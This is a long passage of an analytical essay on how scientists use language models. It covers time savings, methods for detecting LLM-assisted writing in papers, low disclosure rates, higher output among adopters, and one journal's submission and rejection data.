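Since the model's prediction depends on which tasks speed up most, records of how scientists use chatbots should help to test it. AI companies hold the best records. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million scientific messages from 1,819 academic scientists on a ChatGPT plan for researchers. Reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's messages. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026), which draws on about 207,000 research sessions with the company's models, found more emphasis on data analysis. It made up 33.7 percent of Claude sessions and 48.1 percent of sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis*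 (2026). Anthropic estimated that data analysis takes up 27.6 percent of researchers' working time, a smaller share than it has of their Claude use. The scientists it surveyed considered coming up with ideas and gathering data more important to their results than data analysis.

These categories don't match the model's stages. Scientists probably read mostly for discovery, but they may also read to answer a reviewer's objection. Writing can be required or discretionary. Duede and colleagues classify writing a cover letter as a required chore and polishing prose as discretionary development. A data analysis might be an early test of whether a project is worth pursuing or another robustness check on a finished one. The records also count messages and sessions, not hours saved, and a scientist can send many messages about a task that the chatbot barely speeds up.

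Duede and colleagues report that they wrote their paper's text without an LLM, but that two of them asked ChatGPT and Gemini to suggest strategies for the proofs, and another used Claude to look for mistakes in the proofs. Checking proofs is the kind of discretionary development that should improve papers, according to the model. Suggesting how to prove a result is harder to classify, because it could be development or part of finding out whether there is a result at all.

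The clearest evidence about where work is not getting faster comes from a survey of scientists in the United States and Britain in *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, reports that 44 percent of the 637 respondents said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years to later stages of research, such as physical experiments and data collection. Forty-one percent had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses.

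In the model, early experiments are part of discovery. A biologist who studies wheat can get a list of promising soil bacteria from an LLM in an afternoon, but she still has to wait for the wheat to grow. If an LLM saved her only two weeks of the 4.39 months in the example, her thoroughness would fall from 86.5 to 85.3 percent. Faster discovery should therefore reduce thoroughness less in laboratory and field sciences than in subjects where researchers do nearly everything on a computer. But her follow-up experiments are just as slow, so she can't expect much improvement from faster development either.

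The survey also raises the possibility that AI changes which projects researchers choose. The model excludes this because its researcher draws projects from a fixed range of values, and LLMs change only how fast she works through them. Mihai Codreanu, who co-led the study, discussed its findings with Gamble (2026) in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*. About half of the respondents said that AI encouraged safer projects in their own work, though most also reported broader and more ambitious research agendas. If AI draws researchers towards safe questions, it could lower the value of the projects they start, and more thorough work would not make up for that. Codreanu told Gamble that the survey did not examine the quality of the hypotheses in the backlog, so it can't show whether the pull towards safety or ambition is stronger.

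### Hours that never reach another paper

Scientists in Codreanu and colleagues' survey reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, and that they put most of this time back into research. This supports the model's assumption that saved time goes to science, but the scientists could have used it to start new projects or to improve current ones. The survey recruited through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users, and it relied on respondents' own estimates of the time saved.

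Scientists spend part of the time that AI saves them checking its work. Codreanu told Hall that 89 percent of those who save time with AI spend more than a tenth of it this way, and 46 percent spend more than a quarter. Someone who saves seven hours and spends a quarter of them on checks has five and a quarter left. In the single-value example, if checking used up a quarter of the time saved on *s* + *a*, papers would rise by 44 percent instead of 70, and thoroughness would fall to 82 percent instead of 79. Checking makes the LLM less useful, so it also weakens the LLM's side effects.

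That holds only for researchers who do check. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) distinguishes the time a clock records from the time saved once someone has used the finished work. Some of the apparent saving is "moved time", which passes from the writer to the reader or to whoever finds the mistake. Lijo models a worker who trusts an AI *m* times as much as it deserves. She looks faster, but loses κ(*m* − 1 − ln *m*) minutes over the whole process, where κ is the average time it takes to find an existing defect. If κ is 30 minutes, she loses about 9 minutes when *m* is 2 and about 72 when *m* is 5. In research, people who built on the paper would lose much of that time.

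Lijo's model also gives a reason to doubt that better LLMs will automatically mean fewer errors in print. In the model, a worker who checks as much as is worthwhile lets defects through at the same rate however good the AI is, until it is good enough that she stops checking. Until then, improvements in the AI save her checking time instead. As in Duede and colleagues' result, people take much of the benefit of a better tool as speed rather than quality. Duede and colleagues' assumption that LLMs make no errors therefore leaves out a problem that better tools may not fix.

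Researchers may also take some of the saved time off, an option that Duede and colleagues' model doesn't include. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026), which covers workers in general, estimates that people who had used generative AI in the previous week worked 3.8 percent less time on average because of it. About half of the users saw almost no change, while a minority reported savings of more than 20 percent. If academics behave the same way, part of the saving will produce neither more papers nor better ones. Scientists competing for a few permanent jobs may feel less free to take time off, and the Google survey suggests that they mostly don't take it.

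Others may gain little from spending longer on a paper. In Marginal Revolution's *AI and time allocation* (2025), an economist says he finishes many research tasks faster with AI, but the final product is no better because his own talent limits it. In the model's terms, he was already close to the top of the thoroughness curve, so another month on the same paper would add almost nothing. Starting another project makes sense for him, and his readers lose little by it. He wrote this in May 2025, when AI could contribute much less to the substance of a paper than it can now, so his talent may limit him less today.

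Researchers have measured higher output among authors who adopt LLMs. The model predicts this, but so does a simpler theory in which LLMs just make everything faster. Testing the model properly would require data on how many projects people abandon and how far they develop the rest. An experiment that Anthropic has begun could help. Its first stage was a survey of 1,260 quantitative social scientists in early 2026. The experiment gives researchers access to Claude Code at random, so differences between the groups should reflect the tool and not the kind of person who adopts it. Claude Code can speed up both exploratory analysis and robustness checks, so under the model, papers from the group that receives it could be thinner or more thorough, depending on which use dominates.

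## Output and writing style among authors who use language models

Most authors don't say when they have used an LLM, so researchers comparing LLM users with other authors have to infer LLM use from the papers. They usually start with vocabulary, because LLMs overuse certain words that scientists once used rarely, such as *delve*, *underscore* and *intricate*. *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* (2026) tracks 12 such words across six databases of academic papers, and reports that use of *delve* grew by 1,500 percent and *underscore* by 1,000 percent.

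Researchers can use a jump that large in the frequency of *delve* across thousands of papers to estimate how many authors used a language model. The word can't show whether a particular paper's author used one, since people also wrote it before 2022.

### How researchers detect LLM writing in bulk

The simplest way to estimate LLM use is to measure excess vocabulary. Researchers plot how often a word appeared each year before ChatGPT, extend the trend, and attribute any later use above the trend to LLMs. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, applied this method to more than 15 million biomedical abstracts. They concluded that authors had used LLMs on at least 13.5 percent of the abstracts from 2024.

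That figure is a minimum, and it turned out to be far too low. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, explain why with the word *these*. It appeared in 50 percent of abstracts in December 2025, when the old trend predicted 33 percent, so the excess is 17 percentage points. But a third of abstracts would have contained *these* anyway, and LLM use could only show up in the other 67 percent. The share of abstracts written with an LLM is therefore at least 17/67, or 25 percent. In general, if *q* is the share of papers that contain a word and *p* the share expected without LLMs, the minimum is

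(*q* − *p*) / (1 − *p*).

This equals the true share only if every LLM-assisted paper contains the word. Holzwarth and colleagues therefore replaced the single word with a large set of marker words, chosen so that nearly every LLM-assisted paper would contain at least one. In simulations, their estimates came within two percentage points of the true share. The method puts the LLM-assisted share of biomedical abstracts from 2024 at 31 percent.

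Other researchers compare whole distributions of words. They ask an LLM to rewrite abstracts from before ChatGPT, record how often each word occurs in the originals and in the rewrites, and calculate which mixture of the two best matches a new text. The estimated LLM share, α, ranges from 0 for purely human text to 1 for purely LLM text. This estimate depends on the model and prompt used for the rewrites. Holzwarth and colleagues point to two studies that used this approach on the same computer science abstracts and got estimates of 35 percent and 18 percent.

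Commercial detectors such as GPTZero and Pangram are classifiers trained on large collections of human and AI text. They use many features besides vocabulary, but outsiders can't inspect them. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2025), Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues tested GPTZero on samples that mixed human and LLM text in known proportions. It flagged only the samples with the most LLM text and classified those with less as human. Classifiers and methods based on word distributions can still agree fairly well. For ordinary computer science preprints from 2023 to 2025, *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (2026) puts LLM use at 14 percent by word distribution and 11 percent by Pangram. For review papers, which summarise earlier research, the figures are 21 and 20 percent.

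None of these methods shows what the LLM did. 王 (2026), in *90%的生物医学论文有AI辅助迹象*, reports a warning from Andrew Gray of University College London that detectors can't tell text written entirely by an LLM from text whose grammar it corrected. Journals therefore can't use them to pick out worthless papers. Detectors also miss help with code and ideas. But a survey of 816 scientists, cited by Zheng, Hong and colleagues (2026) in *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era*, suggests that those who write with AI are 2.2 to 5.6 times more likely to use it for other research tasks, such as searching for information or framing ideas.

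The methods are also becoming less reliable. Authors have learned to delete *delve*, which hides their use of LLMs. People who read a lot of LLM text may also start to write like it, which would make their own prose look machine-made. Holzwarth and colleagues don't know which effect is stronger, but they expect both to be smaller than the effect of direct editing by LLMs.

### How many papers show signs of LLM use

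Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that 89 percent of biomedical papers contained some LLM-assisted writing by December 2025. They sampled nearly 1.2 million open-access articles with a conventional structure, so the sample doesn't represent all of science. Kobak told 王 that he first thought the team had made a mistake. But the number is plausible, because over 70 percent of researchers in a mid-2025 survey by the publisher Wiley said they used LLMs for help with writing.

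Estimates for other fields are lower. Siler, of the University of Toronto, analysed 7.3 million articles from four publishers (Elsevier, Frontiers, MDPI and PLoS) and found signs of LLM influence in 57 percent of those from 2025. Saad and Ting (2026), in *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance*, estimate that 54 percent of astronomy preprints in 2025 were written with such assistance. *Have Large Language Models Enhanced the Way Civil & Environmental Engineers Write?* (2026) gives 27 percent for abstracts in that field.

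| Papers | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedicine, full text | 19% | 52% | 77% | Holzwarth and colleagues |
| Biomedicine, abstracts | 9% | 31% | 53% | Holzwarth and colleagues |
| Four publishers, full text | 12% | | 57% | Siler |
| Astronomy preprints, full text | | | 54% | Saad and Ting |
| Civil and environmental engineering, abstracts | | 15% | 27% | *Have Large Language Models Enhanced the Way Civil & Environmental Engineers Write?* |

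Much of the variation probably comes from the methods. Authors have more chances to use an LLM in a full paper than in an abstract, and the engineering estimate relies on shifts in word frequency, which tend to understate use. Holzwarth and colleagues think Siler's figure is also too low, because his method assumes that marker words never appear at the same rate in human and LLM writing. Estimates for 2024 alone range from about 10 percent of all published papers, in *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025), to 52 percent of biomedical papers.

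Saad and Ting are unusually open about how much their result depends on assumptions. No one can observe how often astronomers would write *underscore* today if LLMs didn't exist, so they extended the pre-LLM trend in three ways. The estimated share for 2025 was 54 percent under one assumption and as high as 80 percent under another. In further tests it never fell below 36 percent. Because fainter traces of LLM use could be mistaken for less use, they also measured the strength of those traces each year in papers by the few authors who acknowledge using LLMs. The excess of marker words in these papers more than halved between 2023 and 2026.

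LLM use also varies between sections of a paper. Holzwarth and colleagues compared passages of equal length from December 2025 and found signs of LLM use in 68 percent of those from discussion sections but only 32 percent of those from methods sections. This suggests that many authors use LLMs mainly for argument and explanation, where Bender, Bergstrom and West would say the thinking happens. Kobak told 王 that he worries about results sections too, because LLMs sometimes invent data.

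### Disclosure

Very few authors declare their use. He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found 76 that disclosed help from AI with the writing, about 0.1 percent. The rate had risen to 0.43 percent by the first quarter of 2025, when roughly 40 papers showed statistical signs of AI for each one that disclosed it. In astronomy, Saad and Ting found declarations in 0.81 percent of papers from 2025, or one for every 66 with a detectable trace. (Their search had to ignore the Gemini telescopes and colleagues named Claude.)

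He and Bu also examined the rules at 5,114 leading journals. About 70 percent required authors to disclose AI use, and only 27 journals banned it. AI writing grew just as fast at journals with a policy as at those without one. He and Bu conclude that the policies have failed to restrain it, but a rule that permits LLMs and requires disclosure gives authors little reason to stop using them. Such a rule should increase disclosure, but there is little sign that it does. Two-thirds of the 76 papers that disclosed AI use appeared in journals with a policy, about the same as the share of journals that have one. However, He and Bu counted only statements in methods sections and acknowledgements, so they missed any that authors made in a cover letter. Some policies were also too new to have affected the papers in the sample.

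Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed as 0.1 per cent of papers declare AI* (2026) highlights one explanation He and Bu offer for why so few authors declare AI use, that they expect reviewers to think less of them. Authors may also be unsure whether correcting grammar counts as AI use. Nearly all the astronomers who declared LLM use said it was for grammar, clarity or editing. But in *What Fraction of Astronomy Papers use LLMs?*, telescoper (2026) says that, in his experience as a journal editor, authors who declare LLM use also understate it.

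Disclosure became much more common in 2026, at least in some fields. Abrishami's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use*, reports that the share of mathematics preprints on arXiv that acknowledge AI rose from 4 percent in April to 25 percent in August. Six percent credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research. Abrishami's *LLM use is acknowledged almost as often as specialized AI tools* reports that 17 percent of biology preprints acknowledge LLM use. Mathematicians may be more willing to acknowledge AI's help with a proof than its help with their prose, and AI became much better at proofs that year.

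### Output before and after adoption

Kusumegi and colleagues used detection of LLM-written text to test whether authors post more papers once they start using LLMs. They collected 2.1 million preprints from January 2018 to June 2024: 1.2 million from arXiv, 221,000 from bioRxiv and 676,000 from SSRN, which covers the social sciences, law and the humanities. They excluded preprints in the main AI research fields because AI research was growing fast anyway.

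Kusumegi and colleagues followed authors who had posted at least four papers between 2018 and 2021, and counted each author's preprints month by month from January 2022. An author became an "adopter" with their first preprint after ChatGPT's release whose abstract had an α above 0.1. The comparison group was authors who never posted such a preprint, each assigned a random adoption date. The researchers then compared how adopters' and non-adopters' output changed over the same period. This removes the effects of fixed differences between people, such as one author always being more prolific, and of trends that affect everyone. They also left out the month of adoption, since an adopter by definition posts a paper in that month.

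Adopters' output rose by 36.2 percent on arXiv, 52.9 percent on bioRxiv and 59.8 percent on SSRN, relative to non-adopters. In a simpler statistical model, the increase was a modest 0.83, 0.66 and 0.55 papers a year, respectively, for authors who had averaged 2.38, 1.65 and 1.83 papers in 2022. On SSRN that is a rise of about 30 percent, half the 59.8 percent estimate, though the two models calculate the effect differently and needn't match.

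Output rose in all 86 arXiv fields with at least 200 authors in the sample, so the finding doesn't depend on a few unusual fields. Co-authorship is a bigger problem, because Kusumegi and colleagues counted every co-author of an LLM-assisted preprint as an adopter, including those who never used an LLM. When they looked only at fields where papers most often have a single author, the increase was 25.1 percent.

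Kusumegi and colleagues don't claim to have shown that LLMs caused the increase. People who adopt a new tool early may be more ambitious, or may have just won a grant. The way the study dated adoption also makes authors who post more papers more likely to be counted as adopters. Suppose the detector wrongly flags one human-written abstract in ten. An author who posts one paper after 2022 then has a 10 percent chance of being counted as an adopter, while one who posts six has a 47 percent chance. An author who stops posting can only be a non-adopter. This bias would inflate the estimated effect, while LLM users whom the detector missed would reduce it, because they end up in the comparison group.

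Zheng and colleagues largely avoided the first problem in a later study. They averaged an AI-writing score over all of each scientist's papers from 2023 to 2025, so posting more papers did not by itself move anyone into the high-scoring group. They then matched high and low scorers who were similar in field, career stage, country group and recent output. The two groups had been about equally productive before 2023, and afterwards the high scorers published more. This study is also observational, and they say that heavy AI users may already have had better resources or connections. But the two studies have different weaknesses, so together they make it likely that LLMs raised output at least somewhat.

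They are less helpful for judging the size of the effect. If nearly all biologists now use LLMs and each posts 50 percent more papers as a result, submissions to the biology servers should be rising fast. In *How we’re approaching AI at bioRxiv and medRxiv* (October 2026), openRxiv, which runs both servers, said it was seeing more AI-assisted submissions but not "the kind of deluge other archives are experiencing". It gave no totals alongside that remark, and growth of 50 percent over three years might not look like a deluge. Still, slow experiments may limit how much faster biologists can publish, however quickly they write.

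The data from Kusumegi and colleagues end in June 2024, when most authors had access only to models of the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generation. Those models could polish prose and write short programs, but current ones can carry out much of an analysis, so the effect on output could now be considerably larger. The steepest growth at arXiv came after the study ended.

### Help for people who write in a second language

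Most leading journals publish in English, so researchers who grew up speaking other languages must spend extra time on writing or pay an editor. If LLMs remove this burden, these researchers should gain the most. Kusumegi and colleagues tested this by inferring each author's likely background from names and institutions.

| Increase in output after adoption | arXiv | bioRxiv | SSRN |
|---|---|---|---|
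| All adopters | 36.2% | 52.9% | 59.8% |
| Asian names, institutions in Asia | 43.0% | 89.3% | 88.9% |
| Caucasian names, institutions in English-speaking countries | 23.7% | 40.0% | 46.2% |

On bioRxiv and SSRN, the increase for authors with Asian names at Asian institutions was about twice that for authors with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries. The gap on arXiv is less certain, because the main article and the study's supplement give different figures (43.0 and 37.7 percent). Names are a crude guide to native language, since many people with Chinese surnames grew up speaking English. When the software misclassifies a name, it also tends to label it white, so the true gap may be wider.

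Kusumegi and colleagues attribute the pattern to the difficulty of writing in a second language, and differences in LLM use between countries support this explanation. Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that 37 percent of biomedical papers from mainly English-speaking countries in 2025 involved LLMs, compared with 72 percent from the rest of the world. The share was 28 percent in Britain and 85 percent in South Korea. However, countries also differ in how strongly they reward publication, and researchers under heavy pressure might use any time-saving tool to publish more. The study can't separate this effect from that of language.

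These authors benefit under either explanation, and the benefit may go beyond speed. Before LLMs, biomedical papers from countries where English isn't the main language used the marker words much less often than papers from English-speaking countries, but by 2025 both groups used them about equally. A reviewer is now less likely to notice from the prose that an author learned English as an adult, so careful researchers with awkward English have less reason to fear that reviewers will underrate their work. LLM use is also more common at lower-ranked institutions than at elite ones, according to Siler, and researchers at lower-ranked institutions are less likely to have a fluent colleague nearby or funding for an editor.

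### Why polished prose means less than it did

Editors and reviewers have long treated good writing as a sign of careful research. Clear, precise prose used to take hours of work by someone who understood the subject, and an author who put that effort into the writing had probably taken some care with the experiment too.

Polished prose is a useful sign of careful research only if it is harder for careless authors to produce than for careful ones. Suppose half of all manuscripts come from careful researchers, and that 80 percent of careful authors and 30 percent of careless ones write polished prose. A reader who sees polish can then be 73 percent sure that the author was careful. If LLMs raise those shares to 95 and 90 percent, the reader can be only 51 percent sure, barely better than a guess. But the old signal was unfair to careful authors who wrote rough prose. They would have looked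 careless, because only 22 percent of rough manuscripts in this hypothetical example came from careful authors. LLMs help these authors avoid that misjudgment by polishing their prose.

Kusumegi and colleagues looked for this loss by measuring the complexity of abstracts. Their score is the Flesch Reading Ease formula with its sign reversed:

complexity = 1.015 × (words per sentence) + 84.6 × (syllables per word) − 206.835.

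The score depends mostly on word length. Raising the average from 1.9 to 2.0 syllables per word adds as much to the score as making every sentence about eight words longer. As a stand-in for quality, the researchers recorded whether each preprint posted since January 2023 had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024.

On all three servers, LLM-assisted abstracts were more complex than human-written ones. More complex papers were more likely to be published if they were human-written, but less likely if they were LLM-assisted. Kusumegi and colleagues found the same reversal for promotional words, which made up 1.64 percent of the words in LLM-assisted abstracts on arXiv and 0.97 percent in the others. Differences in sentence length were much weaker, so vocabulary accounts for most of the effect.

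Publication by mid-2024 is a weak measure of quality. A preprint from spring 2024 had only weeks to be published, and a strong paper in slow review at a selective journal counts the same as one that every journal rejected. Kusumegi and colleagues therefore compared papers from the same month and field and found the same pattern. They also analyzed about 28,000 reviews of 7,243 submissions to the 2024 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference that publishes reviews of both accepted and rejected papers. Review scores rose with complexity for human-written papers and fell with it for LLM-assisted ones. This evidence is stronger because experts judged each paper directly and their scores did not depend on how long a journal took.

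The authors conclude that complex LLM prose "often disguises weak scientific contributions", but their results suggest that the disguise didn't work very well. ICLR reviewers gave those papers lower scores, whereas they would have given higher ones if elaborate prose had fooled them. Complexity may partly show how much of an abstract the LLM wrote, because researchers with weaker papers left more of the writing to it. In that case, reviewers still recognised weak work, but they had to read closely to do so. This mainly hurts people who used to judge manuscripts by their prose and now need more time for each one.

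Kusumegi and colleagues warn that editors could rely more on an author's reputation or university when judging papers, which would hurt the researchers outside elite English-speaking institutions whom LLMs have helped most. Papers may also be getting harder to read. Tech & Learning's *Academics Use AI To Write Papers Too, Says New Research* describes a study, led by Thomas Walther at Utrecht University, of 41,489 articles in 34 finance journals. After ChatGPT's release, readability fell and authors used more of the words that LLMs favour. These words were more common in lower-ranked journals and among authors from non-English-speaking countries.

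### Citations and topics

Kusumegi and colleagues found that authors cited a slightly broader set of works after adopting LLMs. The opposite might be expected, since an LLM that learned from famous papers could recommend them again. After adoption, authors were 11.9 percent more likely to cite books, though on SSRN the difference could have been due to chance. The works they cited were about four and a half months more recent on average and had 2.3 percent less citation impact.

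A second test relies less on who chooses to adopt an LLM. In February 2023, Microsoft added a GPT-4 chatbot to its search engine, Bing, while Google's search engine changed little. Kusumegi and colleagues used arXiv's access logs to compare people who reached its papers through the two search engines, before and after the change. Relative to Google users, Bing users began to open books 26.3 percent more often and to open papers that were about two months newer and had fewer citations. Many Bing users probably ignored the chatbot, so the effect on those who used it may have been larger.

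A wider range of citations doesn't show that authors read more widely. An author who cites a little-known book suggested by a chatbot, without opening it, would still count in the study as having a broader outlook. Mathijs de Vaan, one of the study's leaders, says in AIChE's *LLMs Enable Scientists to Publish Faster, but Quality Is a Question* that the team could not judge whether the citations were appropriate. The team also counted only references it could match to real works, so the data exclude any that an LLM invented.

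Researchers also disagree about whether AI narrows the topics scientists choose. In a 2024 preprint, *AI Expands Scientists' Impact but Contracts Science's Focus*, Hao, Xu, Li and Evans argued that it does. They considered AI in research generally, including the specialised tools that came before chatbots. Those tools may draw scientists towards questions with plenty of data. Zheng and colleagues, who followed 775,323 scientists, mainly in biomedicine, found that topics widened in the LLM era. The average scientist published in 2.3 fields in 2022 and 2.8 in 2025, about 16 percent more than the earlier trend predicted. The share who published in a field new to them rose from 30.4 to 35.5 percent.

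Zheng and colleagues measured how evenly papers were spread over more than 3,000 topics and found that, in the major fields, papers became less concentrated after 2022. The averages above therefore don't seem to hide a shift by everyone into the same few popular topics. Scientists with high AI-writing scores ranged more widely than low scorers, but they had already done so before ChatGPT existed. LLMs could explain only the growth in that gap since then, and heavy users might have explored more even without them.

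## Submissions and reviews at one journal, 2021 to 2026

Preprints and published articles are a poor record of how experts judge papers written with AI. A journal's own files are more complete because they include rejected manuscripts, reviewers' reports and editors' decisions.

*More Versus Better*, which Gartenberg and colleagues published in April 2026, analyses the files of *Organization Science*, a journal they edit. Lamar Pierce is the editor-in-chief, Sharique Hasan is a deputy editor, and Claudine Gartenberg and Alex Murray are senior editors. They know how the journal works, but they also have a stake in the findings because they and their colleagues handle the extra submissions.

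### What the editors measured

The study covers January 2021 to February 2026. It includes 6,957 first submissions by 11,887 authors and 10,389 reviews by 2,519 reviewers. The editors left out the 21 percent of reviews that arrived as PDFs.

The detector Pangram gave each text an AI-writing score from 0 (fully human) to 1 (fully AI-generated). The editors treated scores below 0.15 as little or no AI writing, 0.15 to 0.30 as collaboration led by the author, 0.30 to 0.70 as collaboration that gave the AI much more control, and above 0.70 as mainly AI-generated. Texts from the two years before ChatGPT served as a baseline, since a good detector should find almost no AI writing in them.

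Subtracting the editors' post-ChatGPT counts from their totals leaves 2,022 manuscripts from before ChatGPT's release. Pangram scored about 5 percent of these between 15 and 30 percent, about half a percent between 30 and 70 percent, and almost none higher. Some papers in the 15–30 percent band are therefore probably entirely human-written, but false alarms above 30 percent are rare.

For submissions, the editors scored only the abstracts, because scoring every full text would have cost too much. They checked this method on about 230 complete manuscripts. Those with abstracts that scored above 70 percent also had high scores throughout, particularly in the introduction, theory and discussion. But some manuscripts with human-looking abstracts had AI-written bodies. The editors counted these in the low-scoring group, which probably makes the differences between human and AI papers look smaller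 than they are.

### More papers, denser prose

Submissions rose by 42 percent. This figure compares January 2024 to November 2025 with January 2022 to November 2023, a period that the editors label "before ChatGPT" although it includes the first year after the release. The choice of dates makes little difference. Comparing all the months before the release with all the months after it gives a rise of about 38 percent, and the editors' counts can be broken down by AI-writing score:

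| AI-writing score | Manuscripts a month before ChatGPT | Manuscripts a month after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 15% | 83 | 71 | −13 |
| 15–30% | 4 | 20 | +16 |
| 30–70% | under 1 | 18 | +18 |
| Above 70% | 0 | 12 | +12 |
| All | 88 | 121 | +33 |

Gartenberg and colleagues attribute nearly all of the growth to heavily AI-written submissions. That is right if "heavily" means a score above 30 percent, since papers above that level account for 30 of the 33 extra manuscripts a month, but those scoring above 70 percent account for only 12.

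This breakdown doesn't prove that AI caused the growth. If an author drafts a paper with a chatbot but would have submitted one anyway, the paper moves into a higher band without adding to the total. By February 2026 most submissions showed some AI writing, so most new papers would have too, whatever led people to write them. Submissions were also rising before 2022. AI is still the most likely main cause, because the sharp growth came after manuscripts became much easier to produce, and authors who adopt LLMs also post more preprints. But as *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) points out, an observational study of one journal can't establish a general causal effect.

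The writing also became harder to read. The average Flesch Reading Ease score of abstracts was 1.28 standard deviations lower in January 2026 than in January 2021. If scores followed a bell curve, the average abstract in January 2026 would be harder to read than about 90 percent of those from January 2021. But this compares only two months. Over the whole period since ChatGPT's release, readability averaged only about a quarter of a standard deviation below its long-run mean, so either most of the decline came late or those two months were unusually far apart.

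Mean readability fell steadily across the bands, from 0.04 standard deviations above the long-run mean for papers below 15 percent to 1.27 below it for papers above 70 percent. AI seems to be responsible for much of this difference. In an online appendix, Gartenberg and colleagues compared abstracts by the same author and found that fully AI-written ones scored about one standard deviation lower than fully human ones. AI prose did better on some other measures, with less hedging, fewer passive verbs and more specifics, such as numbers.

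In a May 2026 reply to the editors, Thiel argues that judging the extra manuscripts would require looking at what they contribute, not just how readable they are. The editors' results support her. Among manuscripts handled in the same quarter, those one standard deviation less readable were only two or three percentage points more likely to be desk rejected. Even a fall of 1.28 standard deviations would therefore correspond to only three or four more desk rejections per hundred manuscripts. Denser abstracts are a nuisance for readers, but evidence that AI-heavy papers are worse has to come from the editors' decisions.

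### What the editors rejected

Papers with high scores fared much worse in those decisions. The table's last column shows invitations to revise, which are normally the first step toward acceptance.

| AI-writing score | Manuscripts since ChatGPT | Desk-rejected | Invited to revise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 15% | 2,754 | 43.7% | 11.9% |
| 15–30% | 771 | 38.9% | 13.1% |
| 30–70% | 717 | 56.8% | 5.6% |
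| Above 70% | 473 | 69.6% | 3.2% |

The last column slightly exaggerates the gap. Of the papers above 70 percent that went to reviewers, about a third had been neither rejected nor invited to revise, compared with 6 percent in the lowest band. Most of these were presumably recent papers awaiting a decision. If the undecided papers do as well as the decided ones in their band, the share invited to revise will be about 5 percent in the top band and 13 percent in the lowest, which is still a large difference.

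Gartenberg and colleagues doubt that editors recognised these papers as AI-written, so they interpret the rejections as judgements of the research. Some editors may still have disliked the style without knowing where it came from. After adjusting for readability and the date, a paper with a score of 1 was 27 percentage points more likely to be desk-rejected than one with a score of 0.

That gap falls to 19 points after adjusting for where the authors work. Teams based entirely outside six mainly English-speaking countries were 32 points more likely to have a paper desk-rejected, whether or not they used AI. Thiel considers this a key finding that the editors should have explored. She argues that reviewers who complain about writing are often reacting to an unfamiliar way of building an argument, and that translating the argument into English with AI doesn't fix that. The editors mention other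 possible explanations, including topics and methods, but their data can't separate them.

Whatever the cause, there is no sign that AI writing reduced these teams' disadvantage at this selective journal's desk-rejection stage, even though LLMs seem to have helped many researchers in Asia post more preprints. Thiel also cites research in which AI detectors wrongly flagged non-native writers more often. That problem doesn't seem to affect this study, because before ChatGPT these teams' abstracts scored no higher than anyone else's.

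Thiel also objects to the 30 percent threshold, above which the editors say authors give AI substantially more control. She replies that an author can do all the thinking and let the AI type the prose. The editors call their thresholds "judgment calls" and say other cut-offs give similar results. Their regressions also use the full range of scores, so the link between score and rejection doesn't depend on the threshold. But the editors describe 30 percent as a "sharp divide", and four broad bands can't show where outcomes start to worsen.

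Her interpretation of the score is better supported. The editors used AI to outline sections, find better phrasing and write the code for their figures, then revised the text extensively, and their editorial scored 8.8 percent. If authors can use AI that much and still score so low, the score measures how much AI wording is left in the text and provides little evidence of who did the thinking.

The journal has published very little heavily AI-written work, and the vast majority of its published abstracts score below 15 percent. Keeping such work out has taken volunteers' time. The journal increased its deputy editors from six to 11 and its active senior editors from about 30 to 60, and some deputies still handle more than 250 manuscripts a year. The editors traced 1.9 percent of rejected papers with scores above 70 percent to other journals, none of them selective, compared with 0.8 percent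 of those below 15 percent. The first figure is only about eight papers, so the difference may be due to chance.

### Comparing papers by the same author

When the editors compared papers by the same author, the link between AI writing and desk rejection disappeared. They reported this in the editorial's eighth footnote, but Thiel thinks it deserved a headline.

According to the appendix, among 2,447 manuscripts by first authors who had submitted at least twice, a fully AI-written paper was 25 percentage points more likely to be desk-rejected than a fully human-written one. When the editors compared each author's papers only with that author's other papers, the gap fell to 5.5 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

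Thiel concludes that the AI effect on rejection is "entirely about who uses AI heavily", which goes a little too far. The estimate is imprecise because there are so few papers per author, and the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 6 points in AI's favour to 17 points against it. The results rule out the original 25-point gap but not a smaller harm. They also come only from people who submit repeatedly, while many of the journal's submitters are newcomers.

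Still, the drop is large, and it changes how to interpret the rejection rates. Suppose editors desk-reject 40 percent of Ana's papers and 70 percent of Ben's, whether or not they use AI. If Ben starts using AI and Ana doesn't, AI-written papers will have a much higher rejection rate, even though AI hasn't changed either author's chances. The journal could still be worse off, because Ben can now send it three papers in the time he used to need for one.

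Gartenberg and colleagues similarly say in the footnote that the journal gets too many AI submissions, whether the tools or their users cause the rejections. That is true for an editor with a full inbox, but the cause matters a great deal when judging whether AI makes papers better or worse. This comparison gives little evidence that AI makes an author's research worse.

It also gives little support to the editors' two explanations for why outcomes worsen above 30 percent: that authors turn to AI as a last resort for weak manuscripts, and that they accept AI output with minimal scrutiny, which Shaw and Nave (2026) call "cognitive surrender". Under either explanation, an author's AI-heavy papers should do worse than the same author's other papers, but any such difference is too small for this sample to detect. Lasting differences between authors, such as their training, topics or how well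 their work suits the journal, fit the results better.

The editors mostly don't advise using less AI. They call bans unrealistic and counterproductive, suggest that journals discuss submission fees, and want universities to stop counting papers. Thiel says she endorses their core conclusions on the last point. She also infers that advice to use less AI may miss the main problem.

### The test of incentives

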